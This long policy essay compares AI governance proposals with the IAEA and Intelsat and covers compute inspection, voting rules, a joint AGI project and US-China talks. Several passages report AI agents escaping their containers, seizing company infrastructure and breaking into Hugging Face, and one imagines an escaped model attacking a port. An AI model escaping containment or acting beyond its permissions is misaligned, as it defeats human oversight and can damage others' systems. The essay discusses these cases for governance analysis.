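Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that AI and nuclear technology are too different for the same kind of control. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and leave distinctive traces. AI is essentially software. It spreads easily, especially when developers publish it, and people use it for almost everything.

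Afina and Lewis's argument is only half right about training. Frontier models need thousands of advanced chips, and fewer countries can make those chips than can mine uranium. But chips leave no radioactive traces, so an inspector can't swab a site to find out whether they were there a month ago. The argument is entirely right about finished models, because inspection can do very little about the ones people have already downloaded, though it could limit the next generation.

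Nuclear inspectors can also measure how far uranium has been enriched. Power stations use uranium enriched to around 5 per cent and weapons use about 90, so Iran's enrichment to 60 per cent was alarming even without knowing its intentions. AI inspectors would have no such test, because a model that helps an engineer repair software can also help a criminal attack it. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than the size of training runs, but concede that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Inspectors could at least tell training from ordinary use in many cases, since training with current methods needs much faster connections between chips.

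Private ownership does not rule out inspection. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants that belong to companies, chemical weapons inspectors visit private factories, and the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power station. Protecting confidential information would be harder with AI. An inspector checking a training run might see the code and data that make a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, as well as its customers' private information. Nuclear inspectors checking uranium need to know its weight and purity, which tells them little about how to build a better reactor. Even so, Iran has complained to the IAEA about the confidentiality of what inspectors learn, and Google would presumably object more strongly.

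Researchers are working on ways to check chips without exposing everything on them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world as raw evidence of what the chips have been doing. The two sides wouldn't need to trust the same processor, which matters if one is American and the other Chinese. However, the method works only on data centres that inspectors have already found.

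According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could start visiting data centres today, but visits take a lot of labour and can't show what happens between them. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, not far from the number of nuclear facilities the IAEA already covers. Above 0.1 megawatts, about the size of the 100-chip cluster, there were between 10,000 and 30,000. An IAEA for very large data centres would therefore need an inspectorate similar in size to the IAEA's, while a strict treaty like the one by Scher and colleagues might need one many times larger.

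Enforcing American export controls could be useful practice for checking compliance with an AI treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live video tours in which an auditor tells a data centre's owner where to point the camera, to confirm that restricted chips are where they should be. Audits could also show how much computing power a cloud company has provided to each customer. If these checks catch smugglers, that would be some evidence that they could also catch a country that broke a treaty.

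The speed of AI progress is a strong argument against the comparison with the IAEA. The trend that Scher and colleagues cite has the training needed for a given ability falling by two-thirds every year, whereas the highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen at that rate since 1957. The Additional Protocol was therefore still useful even though the IAEA took six years to agree on it after the discoveries in Iraq. If the AI trend continued, the training needed for a given ability would fall to less than a seven-hundredth of its original level during a six-year delay. Altman was right to ask for an agency that can react quickly. The emergency powers in the draft treaty are one way to provide that, although they depend on Washington and Beijing agreeing again within a month.

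Afina and Lewis also wrote in 2023 that there was no hard evidence of catastrophic risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone what nuclear weapons do. Wasil points out that the IAEA's founders agreed on the danger. This objection has weakened. Trager reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's own AI agents escaped their digital containers this year, took over part of the company's infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models. Nobody died, and the incident doesn't prove that AI could destroy humanity. But a leading company did lose control of its agents, so governments have less excuse for treating the problem as hypothetical.

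The largest difference is political. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that don't have nuclear weapons. An AI agency built the same way would check that countries like Kenya and Norway were not secretly training frontier models, while leaving American and Chinese labs largely uninspected. To reduce the risks its supporters describe, it would have to inspect the United States and China first, which is closer to what the Americans and Soviets did when they counted each other's missiles under arms control treaties. Scher and colleagues recognize this and take several of their rules from those treaties. Calling the agency an "IAEA for AI" obscures this difference and makes the task sound more familiar than it is.

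Inspection could still be useful. Wasil argues that an agreement on AI would only need to last until researchers learned how to build advanced systems safely, and that an agency that only reported reliable facts would still be valuable. Such reporting looks technically possible now for very large data centres, but not for clusters of a few hundred chips.

### Help with inspection, and help without it

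WAICO resembles the half of the IAEA that gives technical help, but it asks for nothing like safeguards in return.

| | IAEA | WAICO | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Promote peaceful nuclear technology and detect its diversion to weapons | Help members use AI, and discuss its governance | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe |
| Who decides | A Board of 35 governments, without vetoes | A Council of members, with voting rules not yet public | The United States and China, by consensus |
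| Inspection | Nuclear material, mainly in states without the bomb | None announced | All clusters above 16 H100s, and chip factories |
| Response to a violation | Withdraw help and report to the Security Council | None announced | Sanctions first, sabotage or force as a last resort |

WAICO's members could in theory make China's help conditional on inspection. That exchange made sense for nuclear technology in the 1950s, because the countries that wanted reactors were also the ones that might misuse them. But the countries that want help through WAICO, such as Lesotho and Dominica, have hardly any AI chips to inspect. Among the members, China has the frontier labs, and it doesn't need the others' help, so the exchange gives it no reason to accept inspection. China might open its labs if American labs opened too, but WAICO can't offer that while the United States isn't a member.

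## Would shared control spread power or move it?

Most supporters of shared control want to take power away from a few companies or countries, but someone else would then hold it. An agency with the right to enter AI labs in both California and Hangzhou would have a lot of power itself, and so would the people who chose its director. If a ministry takes over a company's decisions, power has moved without spreading. Power has spread if nobody can use the strongest AI against everyone else's wishes and people who dislike one supplier or ruler can turn to another.

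### Companies, governments and an international body

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case in which someone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people), and this AI improves itself so quickly that its owner could dominate the world. Of the possible owners, a company is the least likely to end up governing everyone, because its home state can watch it and take it over by force. No higher authority can do that to a government, although other countries could threaten it with war or withhold chipmaking equipment. A consortium of governments would face even less outside pressure, since it might include the whole chip supply chain and many of the countries able to make such threats.

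However, a consortium's members can check each other, which is Forethought's main reason for preferring one. If one member became authoritarian, the rest could oppose it. The argument works only if these internal checks are stronger than the outside checks they replace, which depends heavily on who votes and how.

Analysts disagree about whether anyone would gain such a decisive lead, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Some fear that superintelligence could find a rival's nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defence. Others expect countermeasures to work, or spies to copy the advance quickly. The paper also points out that if states hurry and lose control of what they build, the winner of the race might be the AI itself. Dividing power among governments would not remove that danger if they kept racing.

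The main proposals affect these holders differently:

| Arrangement | Companies | Single governments | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledges | Keep their power | Gain little | Gains nothing |
| National control | Lose power | The US and China gain the most | Gains nothing |
| Pax Silica | Keep most of their power | The US gains, as do a few suppliers of chip technology | Gains little |
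| WAICO | Keep their power | China may gain influence | Gains a voice, but apparently no authority |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Lose the right to train large models | The US and China gain the most | Gains a great deal |
| Joint project with a monopoly on AGI | Become contractors or investors | Depends on the votes | Gains the most |
| Competition law and public compute | Lose some power | Gain a little | Gains nothing |

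### Thirty-eight votes

Suppose a body of 38 states, the same number as have signed the WAICO agreement, includes both the United States and China and is voting on a limit on training runs. WAICO's voting rule is not public, so the rules below are hypothetical. The weighted votes use invented shares of compute: 60 per cent for the United States, 15 per cent for China, and 25 per cent divided equally among the other 36 states.

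| Rule | Who can pass the limit | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote, two-thirds needed | Any 26 states | Any 13 states |
| Votes weighted by compute, simple majority | The US alone | The US alone |
| Votes weighted by compute, two-thirds needed | The US with China, or with any ten others | The US alone, or China with 27 others |
| Two-thirds of states, including both the US and China | 26 states, if both agree | The US, China, or any 13 states |

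The first rule spreads power most widely among governments. Countries could pass a limit even if both leading AI powers opposed it. But because countries would have equal votes regardless of population, each person in Dominica would have as much voting power as 20,000 people in China. Forethought makes a similar objection, estimating that around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

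Weighting votes by compute has the opposite fault, because it turns a market lead into legal authority. The invented shares somewhat overstate the smaller members' portion. American companies own so much of the world's AI computing power that, if votes followed ownership, the United States could reach two-thirds alone.

A share of the votes is also a poor guide to influence. If members backed a proposal one at a time, in random order, the United States would complete the required two-thirds majority of weighted votes about 77 per cent of the time under the invented shares, and China only 4 per cent. China has 15 per cent of the votes, but any ten small members can take its place in a majority. A government negotiating over such a body should therefore work out which majorities are possible before it argues about percentages.

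The fourth rule gives the United States and China a veto each. The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the body makes no decision. If companies may train models until the body forbids it, a veto protects the companies, and the United States could keep its labs free of limits against 37 other votes. If nobody may train a large model until the body approves, the same veto lets either country stop everyone from training one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes the second approach for mid-sized training runs, which both an American and a Chinese inspector have to approve.

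None of these rules binds a country that stays out. If the United States left and the remaining 37 members voted unanimously for a limit, OpenAI could ignore it because the company is in California. The members could refuse to buy OpenAI's products or withhold any chip equipment they make, but they could do both without a world body. If the treaty gave the body authority to bind members' labs, the limit would apply to China's labs, so the vote would mainly hold back the American labs' competitors.

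### Intelsat and its shrinking American majority

Communications satellites are a precedent for sharing a technology that one country dominates. In the early 1960s the United States was well ahead in the field and could have built a worldwide system alone, but it chose to share one, partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), American officials also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries.

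In 1964 the United States and a group of mostly European governments set up Intelsat, an organization to own communications satellites. Congress had created a private company, COMSAT, to represent the United States. The treaty, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), made COMSAT the manager and gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs. The United States had 61.0 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each.

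COMSAT could win an ordinary vote by itself. Fourteen kinds of decision, such as the choice of satellite or the budget, needed 12.5 percentage points on top of the largest member's share. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so the Americans also needed some European support. To prevent a permanent deadlock, the treaty lowered the extra requirement to 8.5 points after 60 days for some urgent decisions, which the Americans could then pass with just those three allies. No coalition could pass anything important without the United States, because all the other members together had only 39 per cent.

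The treaty protected this majority as the organization grew. New members could take no more than 17 per cent in total, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion, so the American share could fall only to 50.6. (Forethought puts the original share at 60.1 per cent, but that figure would have let it fall just below half.)

In return for these terms, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement within a few years. Both the Europeans and the Americans expected to be stronger by then. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and barred any governor on the Board from casting more than 40 per cent of the votes (United Nations, 1981). An important decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their shares. A governor with 40 per cent could block the first route alone but needed three allies to block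 the second. COMSAT also lost the management of the system.

The new agreement also created an Assembly in which every state had one vote. But the Assembly mostly gave opinions and recommendations, while the Board designed, built and ran the satellites. Small countries therefore had equal votes only in the weaker body. The value of equal votes in any new organization will likewise depend on what the voting body can decide.

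Intelsat spread power, though slowly and within limits. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade, until national and regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables competed with it. Its members privatized it in 2001. Poorer countries had benefited from a rule against charging them higher prices, so competition in rich countries lowered prices everywhere.

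### An Intelsat for AGI

Drawing on this history, the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes that nine countries found a joint project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban all other frontier training on their territory and hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Countries outside the project that also stopped training frontier models would receive cheap access, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade in AI.

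MacAskill would give the United States 52 per cent of the shares, the other founders a combined 15 per cent, and cooperating countries a combined 10 per cent. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The most serious decisions, including those on the values built into the AI and the release of its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders.

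All the founders together would have 67 per cent, barely above two-thirds. If one of them disagreed, the others would probably need votes from outside the group. This check would disappear if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the votes on those shares lapsed. The United States would then have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and only the need for five other founders would restrain it.

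Most countries would have very little influence. If every country cooperated, Kenya would get about 0.06 per cent of the shares for free, half of that based on its population. A seat on the board requires an investment of more than 1 per cent. MacAskill admits that his proposed group of founders is unjust to most of the world's people, but he doubts that the United States would accept a broader one.

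He also argues, in effect, that the exclusion matters less than it seems. Going from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only ten or so. This is a good argument for doing almost anything to avoid a dictator, but a much weaker one for leaving out the other seven billion people, who would have to live with whatever the coalition built. Forethought's second argument is that including every country might favour authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought government by a strong leader or the military would be good for their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join such a project.

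MacAskill adds physical safeguards because votes would mean little if one member could seize the machines. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have a switch to shut the centres down. The project would divide the encrypted weights among the founders, and six founders would have to cooperate to use them. These safeguards go well beyond anything in Pax Silica, whose members had no say when Washington cut off Fable 5. But they would have to work against a host government that could send soldiers to surround a data centre and engineers to disconnect a switch.

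The comparison with Intelsat is weakest on timing. MacAskill's arrangement would be temporary, with a permanent one to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States expected its technical lead to shrink before it gave up its majority in Intelsat. A lead in AGI might grow, and Forethought concedes that the United States would then be less willing to trade away future influence. An Intelsat member that lost a vote about satellites could also lay a cable, whereas MacAskill's project would forbid its members to build an alternative.

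### One project to seize

Hadshar and Davidson, who also worked on Forethought's paper about AI-enabled coups, conclude in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the West's AI projects would probably do more harm than good, though they are very unsure. Competing developers examine each other's systems and have the skill to notice problems, such as an AI secretly loyal to its makers. They also have to sell their best models to stay in business, which gives the rest of the world access. A single project could keep its best model for itself, and someone planning a coup would have to capture only one organization.

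A merged project would also have closer ties to the White House. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a single president can watch one project far more closely than five. The project's designers could still require it to let many companies adapt and sell its models, or limit its right to lobby. But a powerful project could later drop these policies, whereas a company with rivals loses customers if it stops offering good products, whatever its policy.

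A single project would, however, end the race between Western developers, and pooling their chips might give them a longer lead over China and more time for safety work. Forethought doubts the gain would be large, because China might respond by merging its own projects, speeding up or trying harder to steal Western models' weights, and because regulation could slow a race between companies without merging them. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an openly one-sided essay against a single project, concedes that keeping many projects may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

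Hadshar and Davidson mostly consider an American project. An international one would have some advantages because its other members could object to a takeover, but it would still remove competitors. Having fewer projects makes safety easier to coordinate but also makes power easier to seize.

Other joint projects, several of them modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, would try to include rivals. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that even hostile countries could increase their investment in a "CERN for AI" step by step, each matching the others. As the contributions grew, the chance that anyone could also afford a secret project of the same size would shrink. But the paper warns that the result could be one of the most radical expansions of international organizations' power in history, and finds no satisfactory plan for governing it. *Multinational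 AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) is an earlier, broadly similar proposal.

A joint laboratory could also have a much narrower role. Ho and colleagues describe an AI Safety Project in which leading researchers would work on making AI reliable, using ample compute and models that developers had agreed to share. The project would not own a frontier model or forbid others from having one. It would hardly reduce the companies' power, but anyone who took control of it would gain little, and its findings would be useful to regulators everywhere.

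### How the Chinese state directs its companies

Most plans for shared control give the votes to governments. China's vote would go to a government that already has a great deal of power over AI companies. Chinese officials often say that AI must stay under human control. In practice, Chatham House explains, this means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, which is both a government regulator and the office of a Party commission. China's 2023 rules require AI-generated content to uphold core socialist values, so a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public needs to satisfy officials about what the chatbot will discuss.

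The government influences earlier stages too. In 2025 regulators reportedly barred ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia To Bypass* (2025). ByteDance was Nvidia's largest customer in China that year, so the order put the state's goal of self-reliance ahead of the company's interests. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes how the state also uses its own laboratories to bring companies together and pool computing resources for training. In early November 2026, China's main economic planning agency announced that it was speeding up new safety standards and wanted security measures built in during development, Ding and Anderson reported.

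Companies may find it hard to leave China. Authorities are looking more closely at companies that move abroad, and have investigated Manus and several other AI start-ups for possible breaches of export controls, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Officials have also discussed tightening limits on who may invest in Chinese AI companies and treating the theft or leak of AI technology as a national security offence.

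The draft export rules of October 2026 would add to these powers. They contain 23 AI entries, of which six are bans and 17 require a licence, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (roughly, "Revising the technology export catalogue, part one"). One ban covers models trained on what China classes as core data, even if the data never leaves the country. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that another covers AI agents for defence and core government systems. ChinaTalk notes that officials are making exporters register while the revised catalogue is still a draft, which they have never done before. Companies must now register even a change of ownership that puts a listed technology under foreign control.

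Chinese developers still make many decisions for themselves, but only as long as officials tolerate it. In July, Transpacifica observed that the government already had the power to limit open-weight releases but had not used it, and that companies were following different strategies. MERICS doubts that state direction and market-led innovation will combine easily.

Under a plan that moves power from companies to states, a Chinese delegate to a world AI body would speak for the same leadership that already supervises Alibaba and Moonshot. The delegate's vote would give that leadership influence over other countries' AI, but would give Chinese engineers, customers and critics no new influence over China's. In the United States, similar plans could remove a company's power to refuse its government, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

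One possible remedy is to give some votes to people outside government. In the International Labour Organization, each country sends four delegates who vote separately: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. But this helps only where the outside delegates are independent, and China's workers' delegate comes from a trade union federation that the Communist Party leads.

### Competition law and public compute

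Some ways of spreading power don't require a treaty or the consent of Beijing or 37 other governments. Competition authorities can block mergers, so they could stop a cloud company from buying a promising rival to the developer it already supports. They can also forbid a dominant cloud company from giving one developer chips on terms it denies to others.

Competition law can break up a dominant company, but the AT&T case shows how slow it can be. Intelsat kept AT&T from monopolizing satellites, but the company still dominated American telephones. The US government sued it in 1974 and broke it up in 1984. Ten years is too long for an industry in which the leading model can change within months. American law also allows a company to dominate a market by offering a better product, so it might not apply to a developer that pulled ahead by building better models. And competition law can get in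 the way of safety, because an agreement among rivals to delay their models may look like a cartel. Lawmakers could fix this with a narrow exemption for agreements that a regulator approves.

Public compute would help people who can't afford to rent from the largest cloud companies. One or more governments would buy chips and offer time on them to universities, hospitals and small companies, as EuroHPC already does in Europe. Ten thousand H100 chips would cost about $300 million at 2025 prices, not counting the building and electricity. They could run over 500 copies of Kimi K3 at once, but would equal only about 0.6 per cent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

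A public cluster of this size would let researchers test models without asking the developer's permission, though it would not produce a rival to OpenAI. It would also give its owner power. China's state-backed laboratories, for example, provide shared computing but also help the government steer companies towards national goals. An independent research council should decide who gets time on the chips, under published rules and with a right of appeal. Otherwise, critics of the government may be denied access. Most countries would also still have to import the chips.

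### Evidence that would settle the question

Much depends on how long a lead in AI lasts. If open-weight models stay only months behind closed ones as AI takes over more research, competition is limiting any one company's power, and a monopoly project would end that competition. If one laboratory's unreleased models move years ahead of everyone else's, the case for putting that laboratory under several governments becomes much stronger. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could measure the gap and, if companies let them, publish the results.

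The best evidence that an international body spreads power would be a decision that its most powerful member opposed but carried out. WAICO could provide such evidence if its Council asked for a safety test that China did not want and a Chinese developer took it anyway. Unanimous votes would be much weaker evidence, because members may avoid subjects that the strongest one dislikes. Intelsat's members made most of their early decisions unanimously while the United States held a majority.

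Governments could also test MacAskill's safeguards before anyone relies on them. Two allies could build a small shared data centre and give each ally a shutdown switch. After one ally shut the centre down, the host country's engineers would try to get it running again. If they succeeded within a day, such switches would give partners little power over a country with a 52 per cent majority and half the data centres on its territory.

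## Would the leading states join and comply?

Voting rules and shutdown switches matter only if the United States and China join the organization that uses them and follow its rules. No court or police force could compel either government, so each would comply only if it thought complying served it better than cheating. The two governments have talked about AI repeatedly in the second half of 2026, but their only written agreements are to keep talking and to warn each other about incidents.

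### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose the two governments have agreed to limit the size of training runs, and one is considering a larger run in secret. Complying is worth 3 points to that government, because it gets a safer world and steady trade. Cheating is worth 5 if the other side doesn't find out, because the cheat also gains a lead. If the other side does find out, cheating is worth 0, because the deal collapses and sanctions follow. The points are invented, and only their relative size matters.

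If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth 5 × (1 − p) on average. At 20 per cent that comes to 4 points, and the government cheats. At 40 per cent it comes to 3, the same as complying, so complying pays only if detection is at least 40 per cent likely. The table changes one value at a time:

| Change | New value | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% |
| A larger prize | Undetected cheating is worth 10 | 70% |
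| A weaker punishment | Detected cheating is worth 2 | 67% |
| A less attractive deal | Complying is worth 2 | 60% |
| Fear of a shared disaster | Undetected cheating is worth 3 | 0% |

The last row assumes the government believes that a secret crash programme has a one-in-five chance of ending in a disaster worth −5, such as losing control of the model. Undetected cheating then averages 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points, which is no better than complying, so the government has no reason to cheat even without inspectors. This holds only if its own restraint would prevent the disaster, because a government that expects its rival to cause the same disaster anyway gains nothing by holding back.

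Punishment matters as much as inspection. If a government expects to keep most of its gains after being caught, so that detected cheating is worth more than 3, inspections cannot deter it. The United States and China can both veto Security Council sanctions, so each would have to punish the other itself, by cutting off chips or minerals or by resuming its own training.

The chance of detection also grows the longer a project runs. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding a secret project each month, they will catch a five-month project about 41 per cent of the time, which is just enough in the starting case. They would usually miss a one-month project.

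### A race, or two sides waiting for each other

These sums assume that the other side complies. Suppose each government gets 3 points if both stop training larger models and 1 if both carry on. A government that carries on alone gets 5, and one that stops alone gets 0. Carrying on is then better whatever the other side does, so both carry on and get 1 point each instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is what people usually mean by an AI race.

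If each government fears it would lose control of what it built, the value of carrying on alone might fall from 5 to 2. Each would then prefer to stop if the other stopped, but would still carry on if the other did. With these numbers, each would stop if it were at least 50 per cent sure that the other would too. Both governments would already want to stop together, so inspectors would mainly have to reassure each that the other was stopping.

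American statements fit the race better. After meeting Xi in November, Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins," using SI for "super intelligence," his preferred term (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). In September he had put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, although the best Chinese models trail by months. Someone who believes that the lead is long and that the winner gets a prize will put the value of carrying on alone much closer to 5 than to 2.

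China's government talks more about human control, but it hasn't offered to stop either. When heads of American AI companies called for slower development in September, the Chinese foreign ministry rejected the idea and warned against spreading panic, according to an Axios report relayed by the Chinese portal ifeng (2026). Washington rejected it too. But nobody has yet offered either government a halt it could verify, so it is hard to know how they would respond.

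### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed technological risks and global governance, and China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which relayed Chinese state radio. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

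The Trump administration discussed AI with China at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of powerful models. He said such talks were possible "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). China had its own motive. An expert in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* said Beijing fears that American firms will build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed.

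Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session of a new AI dialogue during trade talks between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September, and two days later China published a list of eight results. The seventh was a China-U.S. AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. The same item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes an agreement to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has nearly the same wording except for "super intelligence", so there is little doubt about what the two sides agreed.

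Xi and Trump disagreed about how much further to cooperate on AI. Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’: China outlines takeaways from Xi-Trump's Washington summit*. Trump told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up." On 29 September he said he didn't want to govern AI together with Xi because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals (Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*, roughly "Chinese state media: November AI dialogue could focus on classifying risks").

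Bessent sounded more willing. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, though they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The new American rule on rented computing power took effect the same day. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two leaders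 agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship.

A day later, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Only Bessent reported this agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", but did not want them if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

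### What is on paper

| Subject | Best evidence | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' written lists | First session held; a second due in November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written lists | Agreed in principle; no published rules |
| Sharing methods for testing models | Bessent's speech | Expected |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview | In no written statement |
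| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks | No published text |
| Memorandum on military crises | China's written list | Still unfinished |
| US membership of WAICO | A Chinese ambassador's article | An invitation |

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (roughly, "An algorithm must not decide about life and death") points out that China's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. Xi may well have agreed with Trump in conversation, but neither leader's generals have received a public rule to follow.

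The dialogue's second session was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (2026). No public account of it had appeared by the start of December.

The military memorandum shows how slowly such talks can move. It concerns crisis communication and accident prevention, on which the two militaries already have working groups. The groups met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, but progress on the text has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A treaty that opened AI labs to foreigners would presumably take much longer.

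### Beijing's invitation

Just before the Shenzhen summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called on the United States to join WAICO. He made the call in an article for the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, and argued that the two countries could compete and cooperate at the same time, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. China's approach to the European Commission in October seems to have been more formal, since Zerkalo reported that the Commission briefed experts from EU member states about it.

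WAICO apparently cannot bind its members, so joining would barely restrict the United States legally. For the same reason, American membership would be almost no evidence of whether either country would obey a binding limit. Joining would mainly give Beijing's organization the prestige of having both leading AI powers. Trump showed no enthusiasm for that in Shenzhen, where he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

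### Chips, copied answers and fast weapons

Export controls are the most immediate obstacle. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The controls also make any limit on training less attractive to China. If China still couldn't buy the best chips after complying, compliance might be worth 2 points to it instead of 3, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 40 to 60 per cent.

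Washington could instead offer to sell China better chips in exchange for inspections. It is uncertain how much inspection China would accept in return. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they may buy under licence, because China is building its own supply. But he also thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably "many years behind". If so, access to chips better than the H200 should still be quite valuable to China.

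Accusations of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, have added to the distrust. A company can do this through customer accounts by sending a very large number of questions and saving the answers. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the AI dialogue began, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended the practice in July as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

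The dispute over distillation affects how much each side has to gain from a deal. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the United States could lengthen its lead by policing accounts better, and would have less need to bargain with Beijing. If the official is wrong, Washington may pass up an agreement while pursuing a lead it won't get. Distillation also complicates joint safety tests, because Chinese experts who question an American model will see its answers, although a test probably needs far fewer answers than distillation does.

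Promises about military AI are hard to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what counts as a major military action or how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer might approve a whole campaign and leave every strike to software, and an outsider studying the damage could not tell whether a person had approved each strike. Both militaries also have reasons to adopt AI quickly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, and in September US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

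Inspectors would face all of this distrust at once, which is a reason to start with checks that don't require anyone to enter a lab.

### Dangers that neither side can handle alone

Governments have stronger reasons to cooperate than they did at the Geneva talks, because loss of control has since happened, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident is also hard to reconcile with Bessent's statement, reported by Frudd, that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models.

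Suppose an escaped American model damages a Chinese port's computers. Chinese officials may mistake this for a US government attack and prepare to retaliate. An early warning through the incident channel could prevent this mistake, especially if it arrived before China noticed the damage. A later call would be less convincing, because a government that had ordered the attack would also blame an escaped model.

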